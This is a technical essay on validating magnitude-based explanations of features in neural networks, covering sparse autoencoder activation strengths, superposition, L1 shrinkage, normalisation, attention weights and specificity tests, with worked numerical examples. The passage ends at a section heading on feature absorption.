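# Validating magnitude-based explanations of features inside neural networks

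## Features inside a network and the numbers attached to them

A magnitude-based explanation is a claim about a neural network that rests on the size of some number inside it. For example, a researcher might find a unit that becomes active when a language model processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge, measure high activity on one sentence, and infer that the idea of the bridge strongly influences what the model writes next. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which internal computations produce a trained network's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into components, form hypotheses about what each component does, and test those hypotheses. Every step produces many numbers, and researchers can easily accept a large one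 in place of a test.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers then revises. Activations are the values these computations produce on a particular input. They change with the prompt, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. If a layer has *n* numbers per token, its activations at one token are a point in an *n*-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

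In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. This vector is called the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has its own. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, and the layers between them, called multi-layer perceptrons, process each position separately. Late in the network, the residual stream is the sum of everything the earlier layers added. A last step converts that sum into logits, one raw score per possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

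### Concepts as directions

Some neurons stand for a single thing, but in large language models this seems to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the input, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the coordinates of a layer, and an activation vector can extend a long way along it or hardly at all.

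The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and committed to none, though they leaned towards "whatever a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to". Here, a feature is a learned unit inside the network, together with its direction, and a concept is the human-described property, such as sadness or the Golden Gate Bridge, that somebody claims the feature represents.

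According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store concepts as directions and an activation vector is a weighted sum of them:

$$\mathbf{x} = a_1\hat{\mathbf{d}}_1 + a_2\hat{\mathbf{d}}_2 + \dots$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is a vector of length 1 and $a_i$ is the amount of it. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

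Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), breaks linearity into two requirements: features combine by addition, and a more intense feature is the same vector made longer. Magnitude-based explanations lean on the scaling requirement in particular. Without it, the distance along a direction would not measure an amount of anything. (Olah also wrote that he was not at all confident his definitions would last.)

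*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some concepts need more than one dimension, so a single direction may also be too little to represent them. Olah replies that such features can still be linear if angle represents the meaning and length represents the intensity. If a network arranges the days of the week around a circle, for example, a modest value along the "Tuesday" direction could come from a weak Tuesday or a strong Wednesday, and we could not tell which from that value alone.

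Even for a clean, one-dimensional feature, it is not obvious what $a_i$ measures. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish properties that come in degrees, such as loudness or redness, from things that do not, such as a particular bridge. For loudness, a larger activation may well track more loudness in the scene. For the Golden Gate Bridge, they read the magnitude as an internal strength of representation, roughly how much evidence the input gives for the bridge, or how salient it makes the bridge for predicting the next token. This distinction seems right, and it means that the same kind of number may need a different reading from one feature to the next.

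### More directions than dimensions

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but language models appear to represent far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do this by using directions that are almost at right angles. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with *n*. However, they cause interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. A network can function despite this interference if its features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once.

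Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a toy network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. They cautioned that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

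*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, works out how the pentagon affects a measurement. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, projecting the activation vector onto direction 1 gives 1.31. If only feature 2 is active, the reading for feature 1 is still 0.31. If features 1 and 3 are active, whose directions are 144° apart, the reading for feature 1 falls to 0.19. So a plain projection can give a reading that is too high or too low for an active feature, or a positive reading for an absent one.

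### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network trained to undo this overlap by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The formulas below follow *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which describes SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model.

The encoder decides how active each feature is:

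$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ and the bias $b_i$ are learned, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder adds the active features back together:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over many activations, the loss

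$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert$$

The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Without the factor $\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert$, training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking every $f_i$ and enlarging every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. For the same reason, Templeton and colleagues take the product $a_i = f_i\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert$ as the feature's activation. "Activation strength" refers to this product.

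Their three SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The error term, $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, and no feature's magnitude accounts for it.

The loss also affects activation strengths. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example in which two dimensions encode colour, with red along one axis and blue along the other, so that purple is the vector (1, 1). An SAE with directions of length 1 for red, blue and purple can write (1, 1) as red at 1 plus blue at 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or as purple alone at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. The red feature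 then has strength 0 even though the input's red coordinate is 1. An activation strength is always relative to a dictionary, and another SAE on the same layer may divide the same vector differently.

### Two features by hand

Take a residual stream with two dimensions and an SAE with two features. (Two features in two dimensions is not superposition, but the directions overlap, and that is enough to show the arithmetic.) Let the decoder directions be

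$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (2,\,0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = (0.6,\,0.8)$$

with lengths 2 and 1. Let the encoder vectors be $\mathbf{e}_1 = (0.5,\,-0.375)$ and $\mathbf{e}_2 = (0,\,1.25)$, with biases $b_1 = 0$ and $b_2 = -0.5$, and let the decoder bias be zero. The input is $\mathbf{x} = (3.2,\,1.6)$.

The encoder gives

$$f_1 = 0.5\times3.2 - 0.375\times1.6 = 1.0$$
$$f_2 = 1.25\times1.6 - 0.5 = 1.5$$

Both results are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The decoder outputs $1.0\times(2,0) + 1.5\times(0.6,0.8) = (2.9,\,1.2)$, which differs from the input by (0.3, 0.4), a squared error of 0.25. The activation strengths are $1.0\times2 = 2.0$ for feature 1 and $1.5\times1 = 1.5$ for feature 2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0.25 + 0.1\times(2.0+1.5) = 0.60$.

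Going by the raw encoder outputs, feature 2 is the more active. Scaling by decoder length reverses the order.

The negative entry in $\mathbf{e}_1$ removes interference. On the input (1.2, 1.6), which is twice $\mathbf{d}_2$, a plain projection onto the direction of feature 1 would return 1.2, but the encoder returns 0.

### Ways of intervening

Reading a running model's activations does not change what the model does. To find out what a feature contributes, researchers change it during a run and compare the outputs.

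Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, or to a reference value such as its average over a dataset, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Clamping holds the activation at any chosen value, so ablation to zero is a special case. Steering pushes a feature up or down while the model runs, either by adding a multiple of its direction or by clamping. The two methods can produce different activations. Adding 3 units takes a feature from 2 to 5 at one token and from 0 to 3 at another, whereas clamping at 3 produces 3 at both.

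Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. A researcher runs the model on a prompt about the Colosseum, records an activation, and copies it into the same place in a run on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the copied activation carried something that the answer depends on.

Intervening through an SAE requires deciding how to handle the error term. When Templeton and colleagues steer, they split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and an error term, edit one feature in the reconstruction, and add the error back unchanged. The edit therefore adds a multiple of that feature's decoder direction to the residual stream. They steer at every token position but ablate at one specific position, so the effects of the two are not directly comparable. They also clamp some features to negative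 values, which the encoder cannot output.

### The magnitudes in use

This literature relies mainly on six kinds of number. To compare them, we add a downstream output to the toy example. Let $L$ be this output, here the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens. (Other studies use the probability of a token, or the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another.) Suppose that $L = x_1 - 2$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate of the residual stream, except that $L$ never goes below 0 or above 2. On the input above, $L = 1.2$.

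| Magnitude | Formula | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation strength | $a_i = f_i\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert$ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Size of contribution to the residual stream | $\lVert f_i\mathbf{d}_i\rVert / s$ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Attribution | $f_i\,(\nabla L\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$ | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Ablation effect | $L(\mathbf{x}) - L(\mathbf{x} - f_i\mathbf{d}_i)$ | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Steering response, clamped at $c = 2a_i$ | $L(\mathbf{x} + (c-a_i)\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i) - L(\mathbf{x})$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
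| Weight size | $\lvert\mathbf{u}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\rvert$ | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A feature's contribution is the vector it adds to the stream. The vector's length equals the activation strength unless the SAE's designers rescaled the activations by a factor $s$ before training, as Anthropic's team did. In the toy case, $s = 1$.

Attribution uses the gradient $\nabla L$, the rate at which the output changes as the residual stream moves, to make a straight-line estimate of ablation's effect. It takes less compute than ablation because one gradient serves every feature, while ablation needs a new run for each. The estimate is exact for feature 2 but too high for feature 1, because removing feature 1 takes $x_1$ from 3.2 to 1.2 and the output stops falling once $x_1$ reaches 2. The table gives ablation effects as a drop in $L$, so a positive number means that the feature was raising the output.

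Steering is constrained by the output's upper limit of 2. Doubling either feature raises the output to that limit, so the increase is 0.8 in both cases, and doubling the feature again would have no further effect.

Unlike the other numbers, weight size does not depend on the input, so it stays the same even on text where the feature never becomes active. The vector $\mathbf{u}$, here (1, 0), holds the weights with which some later unit reads the residual stream, and the formula gives the strength of the connection from a feature to that unit. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues call such a connection between components in different layers a "virtual weight".

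### Three claims that one number cannot carry

Templeton and colleagues used a prompt in which John says that he wants to be alone right now, and the model has to complete "John feels". A feature that they interpret as sadness is active on those last two words. If its activation strength there were 6 (a made-up figure), someone who reported that number as a measure of importance might mean any of three things.

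One is a presence claim, that the concept is present in the text to a certain degree. This claim concerns only the relation between the feature and the text, so the feature's downstream effects are irrelevant to it. "Degree" is ambiguous, as Beckmann and Queloz point out. A value of 6 might mean that John is very sad or that the text makes it very likely that he is sad at all.

Another is an effect claim, that the feature changed a particular output by a particular amount on a particular prompt, for instance by raising the logit of "sad" relative to "happy". A feature's presence does not imply that it has an effect. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond to something consistently and have no function. In the toy network, a feature pointing along (0, 1) could be arbitrarily active without changing $L$. An effect also does not show that the feature's label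 is right, because an ablation removes the same vector whatever its label.

The last claim is that behaviour changes in proportion to the feature, so that doubling the sadness feature doubles the shift towards gloomy text. Measuring the effect at one strength does not establish this. In the toy case, removing feature 1 causes a loss of 1.2, adding the same amount again produces a gain of 0.8, and adding that amount once more has no effect.

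Researchers already separate some of these claims. Templeton and colleagues separately test whether "the concept is present when the feature is active" and whether "intervening on the feature produces the relevant behaviour", and Sharkey and colleagues review explanations of what makes a component activate separately from explanations of what it does downstream. One claim tends to be mistaken for another later, when a single figure goes into a summary without the procedure that produced it. Showing that a concept is present requires a test against text in which somebody has independently judged whether the concept occurs, and how strongly. Showing that a feature has an effect requires intervening on it in the context at issue, and showing that the effect is proportional requires repeating that intervention at several strengths.

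## Saying which magnitude is meant and on what scale

Nobody can test the claim that a sadness feature has a strength of 6 without knowing what the 6 measures. The number needs a unit, because an SAE's raw encoder outputs and its activation strengths can differ by any factor, and a token position, because "John" and "feels" each have their own residual stream. If the number summarises many tokens, the reader also needs to know whether it is the largest value, an average, or the share of tokens on which the feature was active.

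The number also needs a baseline. An SAE measures a feature's strength from zero. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) instead builds some features from averages. Its vector for "Mary" is the model's average activation over all prompts in which Mary plays a given role, minus the average over all prompts, so the vector's length is a distance from the average activation. The choice of baseline can matter a lot. If a feature sits at 5 on almost any text and rises to 6 on the sentence about John, its strength measured from zero is 6, but only 1 unit of that distinguishes the sentence from other text.

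### One contribution at two scales

Suppose that a feature has a raw activation of 2 and a decoder direction of length 3, so it adds a vector of length 6 to the reconstruction. Now divide the direction by 3 and multiply the feature's encoder weights and bias by 3. The raw activation becomes 6, the direction has length 1, and the feature adds exactly the same vector as before. For any positive number $c$,

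$$f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i = (c f_i)\left(\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{c}\right)$$

Ablating the feature removes the same vector in both versions, so no experiment on the language model can distinguish them. Whether the raw activation is 2 or 6 depends on how the SAE was set up.

Researchers knew about this ambiguity long before they trained SAEs on language models. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) mentions it as a consequence of penalising activations by their size, and avoids it by giving every decoder direction a length of 1. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) imposes the same constraint. That gives an activation strength of 6 here, as does multiplying by the length afterwards, but some networks follow neither convention. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) leaves the decoder lengths free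 in its transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Anyone who ranks the features of such a transcoder by activation has to multiply each activation by its decoder length first.

A feature's strength also depends on the scale of the input, and without a fixed scale the same feature could have almost any strength. Before training, Templeton and colleagues rescale the model's activations so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, the width of Google's Gemma-2-2B, a typical activation vector would have length 48, and a feature at strength 6 would be an eighth as long.

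### How the L1 penalty shrinks activations

The penalty on activity in the SAE loss is an L1 penalty, meaning that it grows in proportion to each activation. It makes features sparse, but it also biases the strengths of the features that remain active. To see this, take a single feature with a direction of length 1. Let $a$ be its true value on some input and $z$ the value that the SAE assigns. The loss is

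$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $z$ to zero gives $-2(a-z)+\lambda = 0$, so

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best available value is $z=0$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, every active feature loses 0.25. A true value of 1 becomes 0.75, a loss of 25%, while a true value of 4 becomes 3.75, a loss of about 6%. A true value of 0.2 becomes 0. A feature that was four times as strong as another now looks five times as strong, so shrinkage distorts comparisons between features as well as their sizes.

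The derivation also shows why a penalty coefficient means little without the scale of the inputs. If all the inputs are multiplied by 10 and $\lambda$ stays at 0.5, the feature with true value 1 now has value 10 and loses only 2.5%. Templeton and colleagues warn that their coefficient of 5 is relevant only given how they scale activations. In the one-feature case, that coefficient would lower the feature's value by 2.5 whenever it is active.

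Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same constant loss and looked for it in Pythia-70m, a small open language model. The SAE reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activations in layers 1 to 5, and 99.5% as long in layer 6. The penalty may not explain all of this shortening because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, even an unbiased SAE gives reconstructions that are too short if it misses part of the input. If its squared error is 20% of the squared length of the inputs, its reconstructions will be about 89% as long as the inputs.

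A follow-up experiment by Wright and Sharkey gives better evidence. They froze the encoder to keep the same features active, then retrained the decoder without the penalty and with a scaling factor for each feature. The ratios in layers 1 to 5 rose to between 92% and 98%. In layer 5, features that were active more often needed larger scaling factors, even after controlling for strength, whereas the theory predicts that frequency should make no difference. One correction factor for a whole SAE would therefore not restore the true values.

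Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that allows for ordinary reconstruction error. An SAE's score is the factor by which they would have to divide all its reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the inputs. An unbiased SAE scores 1, and the one-feature example with $a=1$ scores 0.75. The scores of their L1 SAEs were below 1 and fell as $\lambda$ rose.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, checked the activations more directly. They kept the set of active features fixed and searched for the values that would reconstruct the input best. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, the best values were higher on average than the encoder's. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated this check in a toy network and found that the values rose by 22.5%. (Bal is an independent researcher, and the network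 has only eight hidden dimensions, so the percentage should not be carried over to language models.)

### Designs that avoid shrinkage

Several later designs separate the choice of active features from the estimate of their strength. In a gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, one part of the encoder determines whether each feature is on, and another part sets its value. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part. Gated SAEs scored about 1 on the bias measure.

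A TopK SAE drops the sparsity penalty and instead keeps the *k* largest values at each token, setting the others to zero. When Gao and colleagues recomputed the best values for TopK SAEs, they found no upward bias, and in Bal's toy network the average change was −0.05%. BatchTopK, a variant that lets the number of active features differ between tokens, also has no sparsity penalty, according to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025). JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and passes larger ones through unchanged. It still needs some pressure towards sparsity during training, which can shrink activations if it grows with their size.

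These designs are now common. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK to avoid shrinkage, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters as JumpReLU. Shrinkage is therefore mainly a concern with older SAEs, but those include the ones that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, and many of the field's best-known examples still come from them.

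Even without shrinkage, a feature's strength can depend on other features. In a TopK SAE, a feature can fall from 3 to 0 because another feature overtook it, even if its own value before the selection step did not change. Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected the magnitudes of a finished L1 SAE without changing its directions, and this explained only a small part of the gated SAE's advantage. They concluded that gated SAEs also learn better directions. A strength from an L1 SAE may therefore be too small and also refer to a slightly worse direction.

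### Larger features are easier to find

The same arithmetic suggests which features an SAE will learn. In the one-feature case, leaving the feature out gives a reconstruction error of $a^2$, and including it at its best value reduces the loss by $(a-\lambda/2)^2$. With $\lambda=0.5$, that reduction is about 0.56 for a true value of 1 and 0.90 for a true value of 1.2, so including a feature that is 20% larger reduces the loss by 60% more. Without any penalty, the reduction would still be 44% larger, because squared error itself favours large features. Neither calculation depends on whether the language model uses the feature.

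Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Mary". One attention head represents both names in the same activation. Ablating the information about either name changes the difference between the two names' logits by about 0.5, so the names matter about equally by this measure.

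The SAEs nonetheless learned features for far more names in one role than in the other. Makelov and colleagues trained many L1 SAEs on this activation, with different dictionary sizes and penalties, and searched for features that matched individual names with an F1 score of at least 0.5. The best SAE had matching features for 85% of the names in Mary's role, whereas no SAE had them for more than 10% of the names in John's. The vectors for Mary's role were slightly longer. As the researchers shortened those vectors, the SAEs found more features for John's role.

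The intervention covered only one attention head on one task, but it is convincing evidence that length was at least part of the cause. A concept's absence from a list of strong features is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it, because the SAE may have used its capacity on something longer.

### What later layers read

A transformer's layers do not read the residual stream at its original length. Before each attention layer and each multi-layer perceptron, a normalisation step rescales a copy of the stream. In one common version, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert/\sqrt{n}$ for a stream $\mathbf{x}$ with *n* dimensions. Leaving aside the learned weights that some models apply afterwards, a contribution of length $a_i$ reaches the layer with length

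$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}\,a_i$$

With 2,304 dimensions, a contribution of length 6 stays at 6 after normalization if the residual stream has length 48, but shrinks to 0.6 if the stream has length 480. The same activation strength can therefore contribute ten times less to the next layer's input at one token than at another.

Normalisation also makes the scaled size of each feature depend on the other features. If, for simplicity, we scale a stream of (6, 8) to length 1, it becomes (0.6, 0.8). Removing a feature that contributes (6, 0) leaves (0, 8), which scales to (0, 1). The second coordinate rises from 0.8 to 1, although the removed feature contributed nothing to it. An ablation effect can therefore include the amplification of everything that remains.

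(Length in the original stream still matters for another reason: later layers need larger outputs to outweigh a long contribution.)

This becomes a practical problem when researchers compare strengths across layers or tokens. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains a single SAE on activations from several layers, reports that the scale of these activations can vary substantially between samples. It normalises each activation before encoding and divides the reconstruction error by the activation's squared length. The resulting strengths are relative to each token's scale, and converting them back to the original scale requires the stored statistics for that token.

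Makelov and colleagues use another relative measure, a feature's share of the reconstruction. They subtract the decoder bias from the reconstruction, take the dot product of the feature's contribution with the result, and divide by the result's squared length, so that the shares add up to 1. In the earlier two-feature SAE example, the shares are 0.59 and 0.41. These shares can be compared between tokens with small and large activations, but they leave out the error term, so a feature can have a large share of a poor reconstruction.

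### The first token

The most extreme differences in scale occur at particular positions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few coordinates can be up to 100,000 times larger than others, often at the first token of a sequence. These values hardly change with the input, and replacing them with their averages makes almost no difference to the model's performance, so they carry very little information about the text. The model still depends on them, since its performance collapses when they are set to zero.

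A single such token can distort the statistics of a whole dataset. Suppose a sequence has 1,024 tokens, and every activation vector has length 50 except the first, which has length 3,000. That one token raises the root-mean-square length from 50 to about 106. If a researcher used this figure to set the scale for an SAE, every other token's activations would be less than half as large as they would be without the first token.

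Many researchers leave the first token out of their analysis. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) excludes start-of-sequence and padding positions from its data, and Quirke and colleagues filter out activations at start-of-sequence tokens before they interpret features. Anyone who reports a feature's maximum or average strength should state whether they left out the first token.

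### Pooling over tokens and positions

Even without extreme values, different summaries can rank features in opposite orders. The following made-up features were measured on the same 1,000 tokens.

| Summary | Feature A: active on 2 tokens, at 50 and 10 | Feature B: active on 400 tokens, always at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 50 | 2 |
| Mean over active tokens | 30 | 2 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.06 | 0.8 |
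| Frequency | 0.2% | 40% |

Feature A has the higher value on the first two summaries, and feature B has the higher value on the last two. A rare feature for a specific bridge and a common feature for punctuation might differ in this way.

The choice of average reversed a result for Quirke and colleagues. They forced activations to be either 0 or 1, hoping to make features easier to interpret, and used a language model to score how well short descriptions predicted where each feature was active. When every feature counted equally, the binary versions matched or beat the ordinary ones. When features were weighted by how often they were active, the ordinary versions scored slightly higher, because the binary versions had more features that were active extremely often and made little sense, including one that was active on more than half of all tokens. A claim about "average interpretability"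 therefore has to specify whether it describes a typical feature, as the equal average does, or a typical activation, as the weighted average does.

The choice of token positions raises the same issue for interventions. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the encoder's own strengths for SAE features with strengths refitted for the same features to reconstruct the activation. They took the difference in a group of features between a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, added it to the activations of one of the sentences, and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are". They did not add it at the start-of-sequence token or the last token of the prompt.

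A fair comparison requires the two edits to be equally strong, and the result depended on how strength was measured. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with 304 inputs, the encoder-based edit produced the other sentence's verb 175 times. When Zhang and colleagues scaled the refitted edit to the same total length across all positions, it failed to produce that verb in 11 of those cases and produced it in one other case. When they scaled it to change the output distribution by the same KL divergence, the two edits gave the same result on every input. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", however, matching the lengths separately at each position gave the closest agreement, though that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. They treat the KL method as a diagnostic because it uses the same outputs that are being compared.

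### An earlier dispute over attention weights

Researchers argued over an ill-defined magnitude, the attention weight, before SAEs became popular. An attention layer combines vectors from different positions, giving each a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. One could easily read a weight of 0.6 on a word as the word's importance to the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading in recurrent networks, an older architecture, on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review. The attention weights generally correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance and with the change in output from leaving out a word. The researchers could also often find very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction.

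Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights on one input at a time and kept the rest of the network fixed, but a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so a proper rival would be a whole trained model that used different weights consistently. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such models and found that their weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler classifier. They also argued that a second explanation does not refute the first, and that the answer depends on what "explanation" means. I think they were right about the test, but their reply does not show that the size of a weight measures its effect. On some of the datasets, a network with equal weights on every word performed about as well, so the learned weights could hardly have explained the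 original network's success.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) identified a more basic problem, which is that an attention weight leaves out the length of the vector it multiplies. A position contributes its weight times that vector, so a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1 contributes 0.6, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 5 contributes 1.0. Comparing raw SAE activations without their decoder lengths is the same mistake. Earlier studies had reported that BERT, a widely used language model, gave a lot of attention to special separator tokens, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at those tokens were so short that they contributed little.

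Multiplying by length still does not answer Jain and Wallace's question about effects, since a later layer may ignore a long vector.

### "Importance" as a known weight and as a loose word

There is one setting in which a feature's importance has an exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues assign each input feature a number $I_i$ and train the network to minimise

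$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the feature's true value and $\hat{x}_i$ is the network's reconstruction of it. Importance here is how much an error on that feature costs. The researchers choose it before training, and it does not depend on how active the feature is on any particular input.

Bal used this set-up with 32 features and a hidden layer of eight dimensions. Each feature was 10% less important than the one before it, so an error on the last feature counted about 4% as much as the same error on the first. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well. Because Bal knew the importances in advance, he could check that the network had dropped the right ones.

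A trained language model has no such list. Its loss measures errors in predicting the next token, with no separate term for sadness or the Golden Gate Bridge. When someone calls one of its features "important", they could mean any of the six magnitudes listed earlier, or how often the feature is active. The closest equivalent to $I_i$ would be how much the model's predictions worsen when it gets that feature wrong, which nobody can determine from an activation.

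## Testing whether activation strength tracks the concept

Once a researcher has fixed the scale, the token and the baseline, a strength of 6 for the sadness feature on "John feels" is well defined, but it may still have little to do with sadness. To test whether it tracks sadness, researchers compare the feature's strength with judgements of the text that do not depend on the feature. Which judgements they need depends on what they take a high value to mean.

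### What a strong activation might mean

A high activation might mean that John is very sad. It might also mean that the text makes it clear he is sad, even if only mildly, that his sadness is a typical example, or that it helps predict the next token. These properties tend to occur together in ordinary text, and a passage about a man weeping at a funeral would score high on all of them. Separating them requires pairs of texts that differ in one property and match as closely as possible in the others.

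| Reading of a high value | Pair of texts that tests it |
|---|---|
| Degree of the property | "John is a little sad" / "John is desperately sad" |
| Confidence that it is present | "John may be sad" / "John is sad" |
| Closeness to a central example | for a bird feature, "a penguin" / "a robin" |
| Salience for the next token | "John, who is sad, lives in" / "John, who is sad, feels" |

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish gradable from non-gradable properties. The first row does not apply to features that represent non-gradable properties, since nothing is the Golden Gate Bridge to a greater or lesser degree. For such features they mention evidence and salience together, but one can vary without the other. Both sentences in the last row state equally clearly that John is sad, but the next word depends on his sadness in only one of them. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model learns to distinguish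 inputs only where doing so helps it predict, which gives some reason to expect the feature's strength to differ between the two sentences. This reason is not decisive, because information stored at one token can also help with predictions at later ones.

Each pair needs many different wordings, because a feature for emphatic adverbs would be more active on "desperately sad" than on "a little sad" even if it had nothing to do with sadness.

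### Specificity at different strengths

A feature has high specificity if the concept is present when the feature is active, and high sensitivity if the feature is active when the concept is present. (Statisticians would call these precision and recall, and they use "specificity" for something else.)

Templeton and colleagues measured how specificity changes with activation strength. For each of several features with simple labels, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, they took about 1,000 activations and had a language model grade how well the label fitted the text, from 0 (no relation) to 3 (a clean match). They then plotted the grades against activation strength to get a specificity curve. Grades were high for strong activations and fell as activations weakened. The bridge feature was strongly active on references to the bridge and weakly active on similar bridges and other San Francisco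 landmarks.

This test is needed because sensitivity alone would not justify the label. Beckmann and Queloz note that a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also be active whenever a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge.

Templeton and colleagues gave several possible explanations for the decline. Two appear in the table above: activation strength might represent the model's confidence, or the feature might respond most to central examples and less to related things. The others are defects: the SAE might separate features imperfectly, overlapping directions might interfere with one another, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low strengths.

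It matters which explanation is right. If weak activations express low confidence, they still carry information about the bridge, whereas if they come from interference, a researcher can throw them away. The curve cannot settle this, because it records only how well the label fits at each strength. Further tests could. Under the confidence explanation, a weak activation should grow as the researcher adds evidence to the same passage ("a bridge", "a bridge in San Francisco", "the orange bridge in San Francisco"). Under the interference explanation, weak activations should appear mainly where some other feature with an overlapping direction is strongly active. (With an L1-trained SAE, shrinkage also makes the weakest activations the least accurate ones in relative terms.)

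*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest examples. According to these notes, the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active, so the name gives a false sense of security.

The objection can hold even when the specificity curve is good. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens. It is strongly active on 50, of which 48 concern the bridge, and weakly active on 950, of which 95 concern the bridge. Specificity is then 96% among strong activations but only about 14% overall, because weak activations are so much more common. Knowing only that the feature was active is therefore not enough to conclude that the text is about the bridge. The name is accurate above some threshold, and researchers who use the name should state that threshold.

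### Sensitivity and feature absorption

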